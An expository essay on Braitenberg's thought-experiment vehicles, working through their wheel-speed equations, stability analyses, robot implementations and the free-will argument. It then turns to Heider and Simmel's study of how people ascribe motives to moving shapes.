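Braitenberg described all this in words. Roboticists use two equations for a vehicle with two driven wheels, and Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó (2019), in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking*, apply them to his designs. If *L* and *R* are the speeds of the left and right wheels and *d* is the width of the axle, the forward speed *v* and the turning rate *ω* are:

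*v* = (*R* + *L*) / 2

*ω* = (*R* − *L*) / *d*

The middle of the axle moves at the average of the two wheel speeds, which gives the first equation. In one second, the right wheel travels *R* − *L* farther than the left one. That distance is an arc of a circle whose radius is the axle, so dividing it by *d* gives the angle of the turn in radians, which is the second equation. If the result is positive, the right wheel is faster and the vehicle turns left.

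Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.6, and the axle is 0.2 metres wide. In the excitatory pair, each wheel's speed in metres per second equals the reading that reaches it. In the inhibitory pair, each wheel's speed is a base speed of 1 metre per second minus the reading that reaches it.

| Vehicle | Left wheel | Right wheel | Forward speed (m/s) | Turning rate (radians/s) | Direction |
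|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1 | Right, away from the lamp |
| 2b | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +1 | Left, towards the lamp |
| 3a | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.3 | +1 | Left, towards the lamp |
| 3b | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.3 | −1 | Right, away from the lamp |

All four turn at the same rate, about 57 degrees a second. Vehicles 2a and 2b move faster, so they follow a circle with a radius of 70 centimetres, while Vehicles 3a and 3b follow one with a radius of 30 centimetres. Crossing the wires reverses the turn, and so does changing excitation to inhibition. Doing both restores the original direction, which is why 2b and 3a both turn towards the lamp. But only the change to inhibition affects whether the vehicle speeds up or slows down in the light.

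Suppose that a little later both sensors of 2b and 3a, which turned towards the lamp, read 0.9, and both sensors of 2a and 3b, which turned away, read 0.2. The aggressive vehicle (2b) is heading for the lamp at 0.9 metres a second, and the loving one (3a) has slowed to 0.1. The coward (2a) is moving at 0.2, and the explorer (3b) is leaving at 0.8. If someone switches off the lamp and every reading drops to zero, the coward and the aggressor stop, while the lover and the explorer drive on at full speed.

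### How far the names depend on the observer

Braitenberg chooses between "like" and "dislike" based on speed. He says that Vehicles 2a and 2b dislike a source, such as a lamp, because they speed up near it, and that Vehicles 3a and 3b like it because they slow down. The two vehicles he says dislike the lamp take opposite paths, one away from it and the other straight into it.

An onlooker who grouped the vehicles by direction instead could say that Vehicles 2b and 3a both like the lamp, since both go to it, and that 2b is the more eager. Most people would say that a dog running to its dinner likes the dinner, not that it is hostile. Someone could equally describe Vehicle 3a as frozen with fear, since some animals stop moving when a predator is near. Mechanically, its "love" amounts to the light slowing its motors until they stop.

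Some words fit a vehicle's behaviour better than others, though. Vehicle 2a turns away from the lamp, moves fastest where the light is strongest and settles in the dark. "Coward" sums up all three facts and "aggressive" does not, so "coward" is a useful summary even for a reader who thinks that nothing in the vehicle is afraid. A 2020 article, *Virtual Vehicles*, takes Braitenberg to suggest that such behaviour invites descriptions that seem to warrant ascribing mental states, but he wrote only that we will be tempted to use psychological language.

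A word for a person's character usually describes a lasting trait that shows in many situations, but the equivalent trait in a vehicle can change in a few seconds. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality* describes a machine that its researchers in Zurich built for visitors aged 12 to 16. Each motor has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, and the pupils plugged cables from two light sensors into whichever inputs they liked. Moving two plugs from one side to the other makes a cowardly vehicle aggressive.

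A builder can make such a change by accident. According to Brown University's notes, some light sensors give lower numbers in brighter light. A student who used these sensors for Vehicle 2a without correcting the numbers would make light slow the motors down. If the motors also had a base speed for the light to reduce, the uncrossed wires would produce Vehicle 3a, which Braitenberg described as loving the light, instead of the cowardly Vehicle 2a.

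The name also depends on what the sensors measure. Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues describe a robot that has the wiring of Vehicle 2b but uses a laser scanner to estimate the open space on each side. It turns towards open space and moves faster there. In a furnished room it would slow down near the walls and steer away from them, so people watching it would probably call it careful, though in Braitenberg's terms it is aggressive towards open space.

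If the lamp is exactly ahead of Vehicle 2a, the coward, both sensors read the same, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp. Someone who saw only this run could not tell Vehicle 2a from Vehicle 2b.

The names are also misleading when a sensor stops working. If someone covers the left sensor of Vehicle 2b while the right one still reads 0.6, the right wheel gets no signal and stops, the left wheel runs at 0.6, and the vehicle spins to the right around its stationary wheel. Loeb's insects with one blackened eye also walked in circles. Someone who thinks the vehicle wants to destroy the lamp would expect it to keep charging.

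### When an approach is stable

Braitenberg left the strength of the connections open, so his descriptions don't determine how the vehicles behave over a long run. In *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3*, the roboticist Iñaki Rañó (2012) modelled all four vehicles with differential equations. He assumed that the wheels never run backwards, that the sensors have no noise, and that there is a single source whose light varies smoothly from place to place.

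At a given spot, his turning equation becomes *ω* = ±*k* sin *φ*, where *φ* is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction in which the light increases fastest. The number *k* is larger when the sensors are farther apart, the axle is narrower, the motors respond more strongly to a change in signal, or the light changes more steeply. In the example above, the difference of 0.2 between the two readings depends on the sensor spacing, how steeply the light changes, and the angle.

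The sign is plus for Vehicles 2b and 3a. If the brightest direction is slightly to the left, *φ* is positive and the vehicle turns left, which reduces *φ*. This negative feedback keeps the vehicle on course. For Vehicles 2a and 3b the sign is minus. A vehicle that points exactly at the source still drives straight ahead, but the smallest error makes it turn away, which increases the error until it faces the opposite direction. Vehicle 2a, the coward, could therefore hit the source in theory, but this is unlikely on a real floor, where small disturbances always push the wheels off course. The signs are easy to confuse. One sentence in Rañó's paper says that 2a and 3b line up with the increasing light, which contradicts his equation and his later results, and the labels on two sets of simulated paths seem to be swapped.

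Even with a stable heading, a vehicle stops only where the light level gives its motors no drive. Rañó set this level for Vehicles 2a and 2b to the lowest light in their area, which is at the edge. Vehicle 2a always ends up at this edge, facing outwards, and stays there. He simulated it from one starting point with 60 different headings, and every path ended where the light was zero. This agrees with Braitenberg's description of the coward, which escapes until it can scarcely feel the source.

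Vehicle 2b never settles at the dark edge, because no resting position there is stable, and it turns back towards the light each time. The equations treat the light as a bright spot rather than a solid object, so the vehicle drives over it and out the other side. In simulations it bounced off the dark edge much like a billiard ball off a cushion. A person who saw this path without the lamp would hardly call it aggressive. Rañó recommends the wiring for robots that are meant to wander.

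The loving vehicle, 3a, needs the most careful adjustment. Rañó showed that it has a resting point only if its wheel speed falls to zero at some level of light. In the example, the wheels stop when the reading reaches 1. If the lamp hangs above the floor and the reading never exceeds 0.9, the vehicle passes under the lamp at 0.1 metres a second, moves off, turns back and passes under it again, until the battery runs out. If the lamp brings the reading to 1 at some distance, the vehicle stops there, and a lamp four times as bright stops it twice as far away. Braitenberg's onlooker described the vehicle's love as permanent, but whether it stays by the lamp depends on how well its base speed matches the bulb.

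Rañó's usual stability test gives no answer for a vehicle that stops exactly at the brightest point. He expected that point to be stable for Vehicle 3a and unstable for 3b, but noted that a proper proof needs more sophisticated methods. If the patch of light is oval, seekers swing from side to side as they approach. He also found that Vehicle 3b moves away from any level of light at which its wheels would stop. According to the Sussex notes, 3b comes to rest facing away from the source, which is possible if the light is strong enough to cancel its base speed. But a small push toward dimmer light lowers the sensor readings, so the motors restart and the vehicle accelerates away.

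Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues added a signal to Vehicle 3a that depends on how quickly the light is changing, because there is evidence that animals use such changes to steer. The faster the vehicle drives towards a lamp, the faster the light it senses increases. This feedback divides the vehicle's ordinary forward speed by 1 − *a*, where *a* is positive when the vehicle faces the source and negative when it faces away. The vehicle moves at twice its ordinary speed if *a* is 0.5, and at two thirds of it if *a* is −0.5. The designer has to keep *a* below 1, because the speed grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. The extended vehicle still has a resting point at the brightest spot, provided the wheel speed falls to zero there. Because it moves faster when facing the lamp and slower when facing away, an onlooker would probably find it even more loving than the original.

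In 2024, after ten years of work, Scott Hotton and Jeff Yoshimi published a book analyzing the vehicles, *The Open Dynamics of Braitenberg Vehicles*. According to *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024), a notice from their university, UC Merced, the book confirms and expands on Braitenberg's ideas.

### Vehicles on real floors

Robots with these wirings work, sometimes with sensors that Braitenberg never mentioned. Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues list a robot with a model of a lizard's ears that finds sounds using the crossed wires of Vehicle 2b. They also describe a robot fish that uses the same wiring, with pressure sensors, to line itself up with a current. It strayed less from the direction of flow than it did under other control methods. In these machines the "aggressive" wiring keeps a body pointed at something. Rañó also mentions a foraging robot whose controller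 can switch between the wirings of 2b and 3b, so that it can act as an aggressor or an explorer.

Building a vehicle raises problems that a thought experiment can ignore. According to Brown University's notes, a light sensor's units have no natural relation to a motor's, and even the strongest reading may be too weak to turn the wheels. The programmer has to rescale the readings, and do it again if the room gets brighter, the sensor gets dirty or the robot moves to a place with different lamps. Background light is also a problem. If it adds 0.5 to both readings, the example's Vehicle 2b would drive at about half a metre a second with the lamp off. In the University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a worksheet for building Vehicle 2b, students first subtract the background from the readings. Their robot then speeds into the lamp and stops suddenly, as the book describes.

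Corners are a harder problem, and the Sussex notes call them the Achilles heel of these vehicles. A robot might avoid walls with the wiring of Vehicle 2a, using sensors whose readings rise as a wall gets nearer. If the left sensor reads 0.8 in a corner and the right one 0.6, the robot turns right. That brings it closer to the right wall, the readings swap, and it turns left. It can repeat this indefinitely without turning far enough to get out, and it cannot back away because its wheels only run forwards. Walter's tortoise could back out of such places using pattern O, its response to obstacles.

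Brown University's notes suggest adding some randomness to the robot's movements, or a timer that breaks off any manoeuvre that lasts too long. With the timer, a robot stuck in a corner would struggle for a while, then abruptly give up and drive somewhere else. The notes say that in an animal we might interpret this as "boredom" or "frustration".

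## Braitenberg's vehicles with several senses: values, decisions and the limits of observation

Vehicles 2 and 3 respond to a single quantity, such as light, so an onlooker has no reason to say that they prefer one thing to another. Braitenberg gave Vehicle 3c four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, all connected to the same two motors. In his description, quoted in the University of Sussex notes, the vehicle avoids heat and seems to hate light bulbs "with even greater passion", because it charges at them and smashes them. According to lecture slides by Ferworn (2017), in *New Perspectives on Intelligence*, it also spends much of its time where oxygen and organic matter are plentiful, and moves elsewhere when either runs low. Braitenberg wrote that you cannot help admitting that it has a system of "VALUES" and, come to think of it, "KNOWLEDGE".

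### What the wiring has to be

Ferworn's slides also give the wiring of each pair, but for light and temperature it contradicts the behaviour.

| Sensor pair | Wiring in the slides | What that wiring does | Wiring that fits the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Uncrossed, excitatory | Turns the vehicle away from lamps | Crossed, excitatory |
| Temperature | Crossed, excitatory | Drives the vehicle into hot places | Uncrossed, excitatory |
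| Oxygen | Crossed, inhibitory | Slows the vehicle and turns it away | The same |
| Organic matter | Uncrossed, inhibitory | Slows the vehicle and turns it towards the source | The same |

The mismatch may come from pairing two lists in order, since Braitenberg names light before temperature and introduced the uncrossed Vehicle 2a before the crossed Vehicle 2b. A student who followed the slides would build a machine that turns away from lamps and drives toward radiators. Swapping the two entries gives the vehicle Braitenberg described.

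The word "prefers" describes two different behaviours here. Uncrossed inhibitory wires steer the vehicle towards organic matter and slow it down there. The oxygen wires also slow it down, but they steer it away from the richer side. The only basis for saying that it likes oxygen is therefore the time it spends in oxygen-rich water, just as the time Vehicle 1 spent in the cold was the only basis for saying that it liked the cold. The vehicle will linger in oxygen-rich water only if the slowing outweighs the turning.

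Two trials would show that a vehicle that dislikes heat and smashes light bulbs doesn't understand that bulbs give off heat, though an onlooker might think it does. It would attack a lamp that gives off no heat, and it would turn away from a dark stove instead of attacking it. Brown University's notes defend a weaker sense of "knowledge", in which programmers build practical facts about the world into a robot's procedures. If somebody chose the vehicle's wiring because bulbs heat the room, the knowledge was the builder's, and it stops being useful if the bulbs give off no heat.

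### A lamp and a radiator

Suppose a lamp and a radiator both stand ahead and to the left of Vehicle 3c. The light sensors read 0.8 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and the heat sensors read 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose also that oxygen and organic matter are the same on both sides, and that their slowing effect exactly cancels the motors' base speed. Each wheel's speed, in metres per second, is then a sum of two signals:

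left wheel = *a* × (right light reading) + *b* × (left heat reading)

right wheel = *a* × (left light reading) + *b* × (right heat reading)

The numbers *a* and *b* are gains, which set how strongly each kind of signal drives the motors. Gallio Lab's *Braitenberg Vehicle Evolution*, a simulation based on research into how flies avoid heat, uses a similar sum. Each wheel's speed is a base speed plus weighted signals from the sensors on its own side and the opposite side, and the weights evolve over generations.

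With the light gain *a* fixed at 1 and an axle 0.2 metres wide, the usual wheel-speed equations give the following results.

| Heat gain *b* | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turning rate (radians/s) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | −0.5 | Right, away from both |
| 2/3 | 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 | 0.8 + 0.13 = 0.93 | 0 | Straight on |
| 1/2 | 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | +0.25 | Left, towards both |

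Someone watching the vehicle with a heat gain of 1 would say that it cares more about avoiding heat than about destroying the lamp. Halving the gain, which might mean changing one resistor on each side, reverses this apparent preference, even though the lamp, the radiator and the rest of the vehicle stay the same.

No component compares the lamp with the radiator. The left motor receives a signal of 1.1 and would run just as fast if light had supplied all of it. The vehicle turns because its wheels run at different speeds, but each speed already combines the effects of light and heat, so the difference between them doesn't compare the two sources either. The preference comes only from the gains and the readings together, and one can calculate it without assuming that the vehicle represents either goal.

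Vehicle 3c nevertheless does trade one goal off against another. With both gains at 1, doubling the lamp's brightness raises the light readings to 1.6 and 1.2, and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp at 0.5 radians a second, despite the radiator. In the tortoise, by contrast, a touch on the shell suppressed the response to a lamp, however bright the lamp was.

A single ordinary bulb sets up the same conflict, since it is both bright and hot. Braitenberg's vehicle reaches the bulb only if the pull of the light exceeds the push of the heat all the way in. If the air near the bulb is hot enough, the vehicle will speed toward it from across the room and turn away just before reaching it. An onlooker would then have to revise "greater passion" to something like "loss of nerve", although the wiring would not have changed.

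Adding signals can also produce an all-or-nothing choice. In Dynamic Field Theory's *Attractor dynamics approach*, a set of lecture slides on steering, the turning rate is the sum of one contribution from each target, with its own strength and range. With two targets, the result is either a course between them or a choice of one.

Suppose that each of two equal lamps pulls hardest when it is 30 degrees off the vehicle's heading, and less at smaller or larger angles. If the lamps are 40 degrees apart, a vehicle aimed midway has each lamp 20 degrees off. A drift of 5 degrees to the left puts the left lamp at 15 degrees, where it pulls less, and the right one at 25, where it pulls more, so the vehicle returns to the middle. If the lamps are 80 degrees apart, the same drift puts the left lamp at 35 degrees, where it pulls more, and the right one at 45, where it pulls less, so the drift grows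 and the vehicle goes to the left lamp. The same rule therefore produces a compromise or a choice, depending only on the angle between the lamps.

### Vehicle 4: instincts and decisions

In Vehicles 2 and 3, more light either always speeds a motor up or always slows it down. In Braitenberg's Vehicle 4a, a motor speeds up as the signal gets stronger, reaches a maximum, and then slows down as the signal gets stronger still. According to the Sussex notes, such a vehicle might repeatedly approach a source, turn away when the stimulus gets too strong, and circle back.

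In a simple version of the rule, the motor's speed equals the reading up to 0.5, and 1 minus the reading above that. Suppose a vehicle has crossed wires and a lamp on its left. Far from the lamp, the readings are 0.3 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so the right wheel runs faster and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. Close to it, the readings are 0.8 and 0.7, so the right wheel runs at 0.2 and the left at 0.3, and the vehicle turns away. It behaves like the aggressive Vehicle 2b at a distance and like the exploring Vehicle 3b nearby. If the lamp gives a reading of 1 at one metre, the behaviour changes at about 1.4 metres, where the reading is 0.5.

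Walter's caption about a creature that circles a light "at a respectful distance" would suit this vehicle better than the tortoise in his photograph. Walter used two relays with different thresholds to get attraction and then repulsion, while Braitenberg needed only a curve with a hump. According to Ferworn's slides, the behaviour has some characteristics of animal instincts.

Braitenberg then put a break in the curve relating signal to motor speed. The wire passes nothing until the signal reaches a threshold, and then the motor starts abruptly at some minimum speed. Ferworn says the thresholds give the appearance of decision-making. According to the Sarah Lawrence College notes, the vehicle appears to ponder, and we might be tempted to credit it with free will.

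Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and someone turns up a lamp so that the reading rises from 0.5 by 0.01 each second. The vehicle sits still for ten seconds and then sets off at speed. If the light flickers, it may start and stop a few times first and look undecided. But the vehicle does nothing to reach a decision while it waits. If the reading stayed at 0.59, the vehicle would never move, whereas a person weighing a question can reach an answer even though the question stays the same.

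The Brown notes suggest setting the threshold at the average light level, with recent readings counting for more, so the vehicle's response depends on its history. Suppose the average is 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way to each new reading. When a lamp comes on and the reading jumps to 0.6, the vehicle starts at once. After 20 readings the threshold has risen to about 0.55, so a slight dimming of the lamp stops the vehicle, though the same dimming would not have stopped it at the start. "It has got used to the lamp" is a fair description, and more informative than "it has decided to stop", because it lets us correctly predict that the vehicle will respond to a dimmer lamp after some time in the dark.

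### Robots with more than one job

Roboticists had practical reasons to take up these ideas, since a useful robot has to clean, avoid walls and recharge without getting stuck between these tasks. In 1995 Dimitrios Lambrinos and Christian Scheier published an extended Braitenberg architecture. The University of Washington's *Extended Braitenberg Architecture Overview* describes the general scheme as one that keeps a vehicle's basic design but adds more sensors, more motor outputs and networks that learn associations. Several processes run at the same time, and each contributes to the speed of each wheel. An onlooker sees the robot switch from one task to another, but no component controls the switching.

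Anil Seth went further in a 1998 paper on action selection "without actions, attention, or selection". He used artificial evolution to design simulated agents that needed food and water and had to avoid traps. Their sensors were linked directly to their wheels, and the effect of each link could vary with the agent's reserves of food and water. This produced agents that sought whichever they were short of, although Seth had given them no separate mechanism for choosing.

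In the radiator example, suppose the lamp marks a charging station and the heat gain equals the battery's charge, from 1 when full to 0 when empty. The vehicle then turns away from the heat when its charge is above two thirds and towards the lamp, despite the heat, when its charge is below that. Walter planned the same behaviour for his tortoises, with glare in place of heat, but it is much easier to achieve in a simulation, where the designer can write down how the gain depends on the charge.

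Each new process added to a vehicle changes the balance of all the others. For example, a strong attraction to a lamp can overwhelm the command that keeps a robot off the wall. Some designers therefore let one behaviour switch off another. *On the Formal Development of Behavioral Reactive Agents* (2016) describes a vehicle called Opportunist, which follows another vehicle without approaching it quickly, and always backs away if the other comes at it aggressively. Its retreat overrides its pursuit, or is "prepotent" in Walter's sense.

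*Go Big or Go Home* (Sanoubari, 2019) used both methods. The paper, written for a university course and posted online in 2026, simulates robots that imitate mobbing, in which birds and other prey gang up on a predator. Each robot moves around a floor one metre square, with boxes as obstacles and a lamp as the predator. A robot that detects strong light turns away and broadcasts a call. Any robot that receives the call answers it and switches from avoiding the lamp to attacking it, and the caller switches when it receives the answer. A robot therefore never flees and attacks at the same time. Obstacle avoidance runs all the time but is weak, so two attacking robots that bump into each other keep attacking.

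Sanoubari ran 60 one-minute simulations. All the robots joined the attack in 27 of them, some joined in another 27, and there was no attack in the other six. Every robot joined in all the runs where the call had unlimited range, in 35 per cent of runs with a range of half a metre, and in none with a range of 10 centimetres. On average, 83 per cent of the robots joined when the group had ten members and 63 per cent when it had three. These figures measure how a message spreads, because Sanoubari counted a robot as attacking when it reported the switch. A call that reaches the whole floor is therefore almost certain to recruit every robot.

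The paper suggests that observers may interpret the robots' behaviour as fear, aggression, knowledge and logic, but acknowledges that no data from observers support these labels. "Knowledge" is the easiest to check. A robot seems to know that it has allies, but once it has switched to attack, nothing can switch it back, so it would go on attacking alone if someone removed all the other robots a second later. In two of the 60 runs a single robot attacked alone, and Sanoubari supposes that the caller never received its answer.

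### The later vehicles and free will

The remaining vehicles, which Shalizi's review describes in order, add abilities that people usually regard as thought. Vehicle 5 has threshold devices that can carry out logic, and it can leave marks in the world as a memory. Vehicle 6 comes from a crude form of evolution, in which builders copy surviving vehicles carelessly and so introduce variations. Later vehicles have two imaginary kinds of wire. Mnemotrix conducts better the more often the parts at its two ends are active together, so it stores associations. Ergotrix does the same for parts that are active one after the other, and conducts in only one direction, so it stores what follows what, much as Walter's learning circuit did for a whistle and a light. Braitenberg also added built-in ways of representing space and time, trains of thought, prediction, and finally egoism and optimism. He gave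 less detail about the mechanisms as the abilities grew, so the claim that a vehicle shows foresight depends more on the reader's trust than the claim that one shows cowardice.

Braitenberg returns to free will with Vehicle 12. With so many wires that strengthen themselves, activity could spread until everything was on at once, so he added a control that raises all the thresholds as total activity rises. Little activity at one moment then allows more at the next, while too much causes a drop, so the relation between one moment and the next is again a humped curve. For example, if a fraction *x* of the vehicle's parts is active, the fraction at the next moment might be 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 then lead to 0.994 and 0.996 after three steps, but to 0.04 and 0.62 after ten. Mathematicians call such a process chaotic because a tiny difference at the start soon becomes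 a large one.

According to a web page about the book, also titled *Vehicles*, Braitenberg concludes that if you can't predict the vehicle's behaviour, you can't deny it free will. The page adds that the behaviour is unpredictable even in principle. This is true only in the sense that nobody can measure the starting state exactly. The rule is deterministic, so a second vehicle in exactly the same state would do the same thing.

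The argument has some force against someone who denies the vehicle free will *because* its behaviour is predictable, since that reason no longer holds. But it gives no reason to think that the vehicle has free will, just as an unpredictable choice between two lamps gave no reason to think that Walter's tortoise had it. A predictable choice can also be free. A friend's refusal of a bribe, for example, may be entirely predictable and still be the friend's own decision.

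The philosopher Patrick Suppes is more careful about people. In *Voluntary motion, biological computation, and free will*, he argues that when an action is unstable, we cannot directly tell whether it was determined in an unstable way or not determined at all. The question therefore stays open for people, but not for the vehicle, because Braitenberg wrote its rule. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs treats unpredictability as a benefit that evolution has given to animals, including some with very small brains, and says it results from flexible decision-making that combines outside signals with the brain's own processing. On this view, it matters whether Vehicle 12's trains of thought help it to act well, and chaos alone doesn't guarantee that.

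### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Watching his own inventions led Braitenberg to what he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easy to invent a machine that does certain tricks, and much harder to start from the tricks and work out the machine. One reason is that an inventor can work directly from parts to behaviour, while an observer has to search for a way back from behaviour to parts. A second reason, quoted in Swarthmore College's student instructions *Lab 4* (2007), is that nobody can determine the mechanism exactly without looking inside the machine, since "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". Braitenberg added that when we analyse a mechanism we tend to overestimate its complexity.

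Two vehicles can be wired differently and still behave identically. In one, each motor has a base speed of 0.5 and an excitatory wire from a sensor that reads the light, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, each motor has a base speed of 1.5 and an inhibitory wire from a sensor that reads darkness, 1 − *s*. The second vehicle's motors run at 1.5 − (1 − *s*), which is 0.5 + *s*, the same as the first's. No arrangement of lamps will distinguish the two vehicles. Covering the sensors won't help, because a covered light sensor reads 0 and a covered darkness sensor reads 1, so the motors of both vehicles run at 0.5. But cutting the wires will reveal the difference, because the first vehicle's motors will then run at 0.5 and the second's at 1.5. Walter had said something similar about his two-celled creature, whose inner connections an observer could find only by interfering with it.

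The law is weaker as a claim about the mechanisms that observers propose, because these usually produce different behavior in some situation. In the example of the lamp and the radiator, with both gains at 1, the lamp alone turns Vehicle 3c left at 1 radian a second, and the radiator alone turns it right at 1.5. If the signals add, both together should turn it right at 0.5. If heat instead suppresses the response to light, as touch does in the tortoise, both together should turn it right at 1.5. An experimenter who measures the three turns can reject one of these mechanisms without opening the vehicle. Loeb's experiments with blackened insect eyes and Patten's with paired beams were of the same kind, and they taught the two men more than watching larvae in a garden could have. Such experiments cannot distinguish between mechanisms that agree in every test, so in those cases the observer has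 to cut a wire or open the box.

Invention, the easy half of the law, also has limits. Inventing a mechanism that does something interesting is much easier than inventing one that does a particular job. Walter designed a very simple scheme for recharging and seems never to have got it to work reliably. Pickering observed of the tortoises that knowing the mechanism doesn't make everything clear, and according to the University of Washington page, one arguably cannot predict at all from its diagram what a sufficiently complex vehicle with memory will do. A successful invention also doesn't settle how an animal works, as the electric dog showed. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, quotes the view that such a model supplies only a candidate explanation.

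A class in Lörrach, Germany, came close to testing the law. In *Promoting scientific thinking with robots*, Carbajal, Assaf and Benker (2018) describe giving third-year students of mechatronics, which combines mechanical and electronic engineering, a small light-seeking robot to study as if it were an alien creature. Its two light sensors and two motors were wired like those of Vehicle 3a, so each sensor slowed the motor on its own side. The students saw it turn towards and follow a lamp. In groups of three or four, they had to explain as simply as they could how the robot did this, then propose an experiment to test their explanation. The teachers suggested concentrating on the role of the sensors but did not correct anybody's model.

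No group found the wiring or anything equivalent to it. The students tended towards complicated schemes, and the group that came nearest proposed a feedback controller. This fits both of Braitenberg's claims, and it is striking because the students knew about sensors and motors and were looking for a simple answer. The evidence is limited, though, because the groups had only minutes to discuss their models, and the class ran out of time, so the teachers explained the answer. Engineering students may also have looked for a controller because their courses teach them to build one.

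The students' experiments worked better than their guesses. Each group stated in advance what it expected to see, so it could easily check whether its model predicted the robot's behaviour. Several students reworked failed models without being told to. Comparing the robot's wheel speeds in light and darkness would have helped them a good deal. The wheels turn fastest in the dark, which is hard to explain if a controller is steering towards a lamp but is what inhibitory wires produce. Some groups might well have found this with another hour and a stopwatch. Carbajal and colleagues did not ask a second class to build a light-seeking robot from scratch, so the exercise doesn't show how much easier building one would have been.

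## What people say when they watch simple moving things

Braitenberg made up the onlooker who calls his vehicles cowardly or loving, and Walter wrote or approved the captions describing his tortoise as discerning. Neither man collected descriptions from independent observers. By 1944, psychologists had collected such descriptions of moving cardboard shapes, and later researchers have used LEGO machines, computer animations and video game opponents.

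### Two triangles, a disc and a house

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel describe a film of about two and a half minutes that they made at Smith College in Massachusetts. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and moved them slightly between exposures. The only other thing in the picture is a rectangle, the "house", with a section that opens and closes like a door. While the two triangles repeatedly bump into each other, the disc enters the house. The large triangle goes in after it. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two of them shut the large triangle inside. When the large triangle emerges, it follows them twice around the house. After they leave the picture, it hits the walls of the house until the walls break.

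Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 female students only to write down what happened. One used almost purely geometrical terms, but even she ended by calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, nearly always people but in two cases birds. Nineteen of the 34 told a connected story. In the one that Heider and Simmel thought representative, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who arrives with another man. The men fight, the couple escape, and the first man is too furious to open his own door and smashes his way through the walls.

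This is good evidence that people use such words without prompting. But the film had a plot. Heider and Simmel positioned the shapes by hand, and their own list of scenes includes a fight and a chase, because they thought a geometrical description would be too hard to follow. A viewer who wrote "chase" was therefore recognising something the film-makers had put there. Walter's tortoises had no plot, so a spectator who saw two of them compete for the hutch was adding the story.

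Heider and Simmel instead told a second group, of 36 women, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and gave them ten questions to answer afterwards.

| Question | Most common kind of answer | Women giving it, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person is the large triangle? | Aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully | 35 |
| Why did it break the house? | It was angry or thwarted because the others had escaped | 34 |
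| Why did the disc go into the house? | For protection, or because the fight frightened it | 33 |
| What did the disc do when it was in there with the large triangle? | Shrank from it or tried to get away | 33 |
| What kind of person is the disc? | Timid, dependent | 27 |
| Why did the two triangles fight? | They were two men fighting over a woman, the disc | 18 |

In the first row, 97 per cent of the group called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. The figure shows how closely people agree once they have started to see persons. It doesn't show that people spontaneously see an aggressive triangle, because the instructions had already presented it as a person and another question assumed there had been a fight. Even the women who thought the other two shapes had teased the large triangle described it as a bully. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the way it keeps hitting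 the small triangle until the small one stands motionless against the wall.

A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. They were again told to see the shapes as persons, and all but two did. Their stories had much less in common. In one, Man finds himself in chaos and is disturbed by Woman and Evil. In another, the large triangle is a prisoner whose executioner has come to the cell. In a third, a married couple quarrels over a child. The shapes and their paths were the same as before, so the earlier agreement must have depended on the order of events.

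### Who moves first

Heider and Simmel thought that viewers' stories depended mostly on which shape they took to be the source of a movement. When the large triangle runs up to the small one and stops, and the small one moves off in the same direction, people see the large triangle hit the small one. In the reversed film, they see the small triangle hit the large one. When a triangle and the door move slowly together, nothing at that moment shows which is moving the other. But viewers always said that the triangle moved the door, whichever way the film ran, because the triangle also moves by itself elsewhere in the film and the door never does.

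When one shape follows another without touching it, viewers can see the one behind as chasing or the one in front as leading. Almost everyone who saw the film forwards said that the large triangle chased the other two shapes. In the reversed film the large triangle goes in front, and only 13 viewers mentioned the scene clearly enough to count. Four said that the pair chased it, and they had described it as a wrongdoer, or as timid, cowardly or cautious. Five said that it led the pair, and they saw it as a bully, or as a person of initiative with a house to sell. These viewers may have decided on the triangle's character first and interpreted the movement to match, or inferred its character from the movement.

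In the photograph of Elmer and Elsie near the hutch, Elsie crosses Elmer's track and goes to the light. A viewer who already thinks of the two as competitors can see her winning a race, while one who thinks of them as friends could as easily see her showing Elmer the way.

Heider and Simmel called their analysis tentative because they had made one film and had not varied its features one at a time, which later experimenters did. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two nearly identical displays. In one, a red circle hits a green circle, which moves off. In the other, the green circle moves off before the red one reaches it. The circles in the second display look alive, and it is hard not to think that the red one wants to catch the green one and that the green one wants to get away. Changes of speed and direction have a similar effect. Bossema calls them crucial to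 the attribution of intention in a student thesis on how a robot's body movements affect the stance people take towards it.

How the shapes look seems to matter less than how they move. *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (Varrier, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on this. When Berry and colleagues distorted the shapes in the Heider and Simmel film, viewers still described them as people. Abell and colleagues found that the same triangles can seem to chase and fight, or just drift, depending on how they move. Shape did matter in one experiment by Gao and colleagues. People escaped a pursuer more successfully when it was a dart than when it was a disc, presumably because a dart shows where it is heading.

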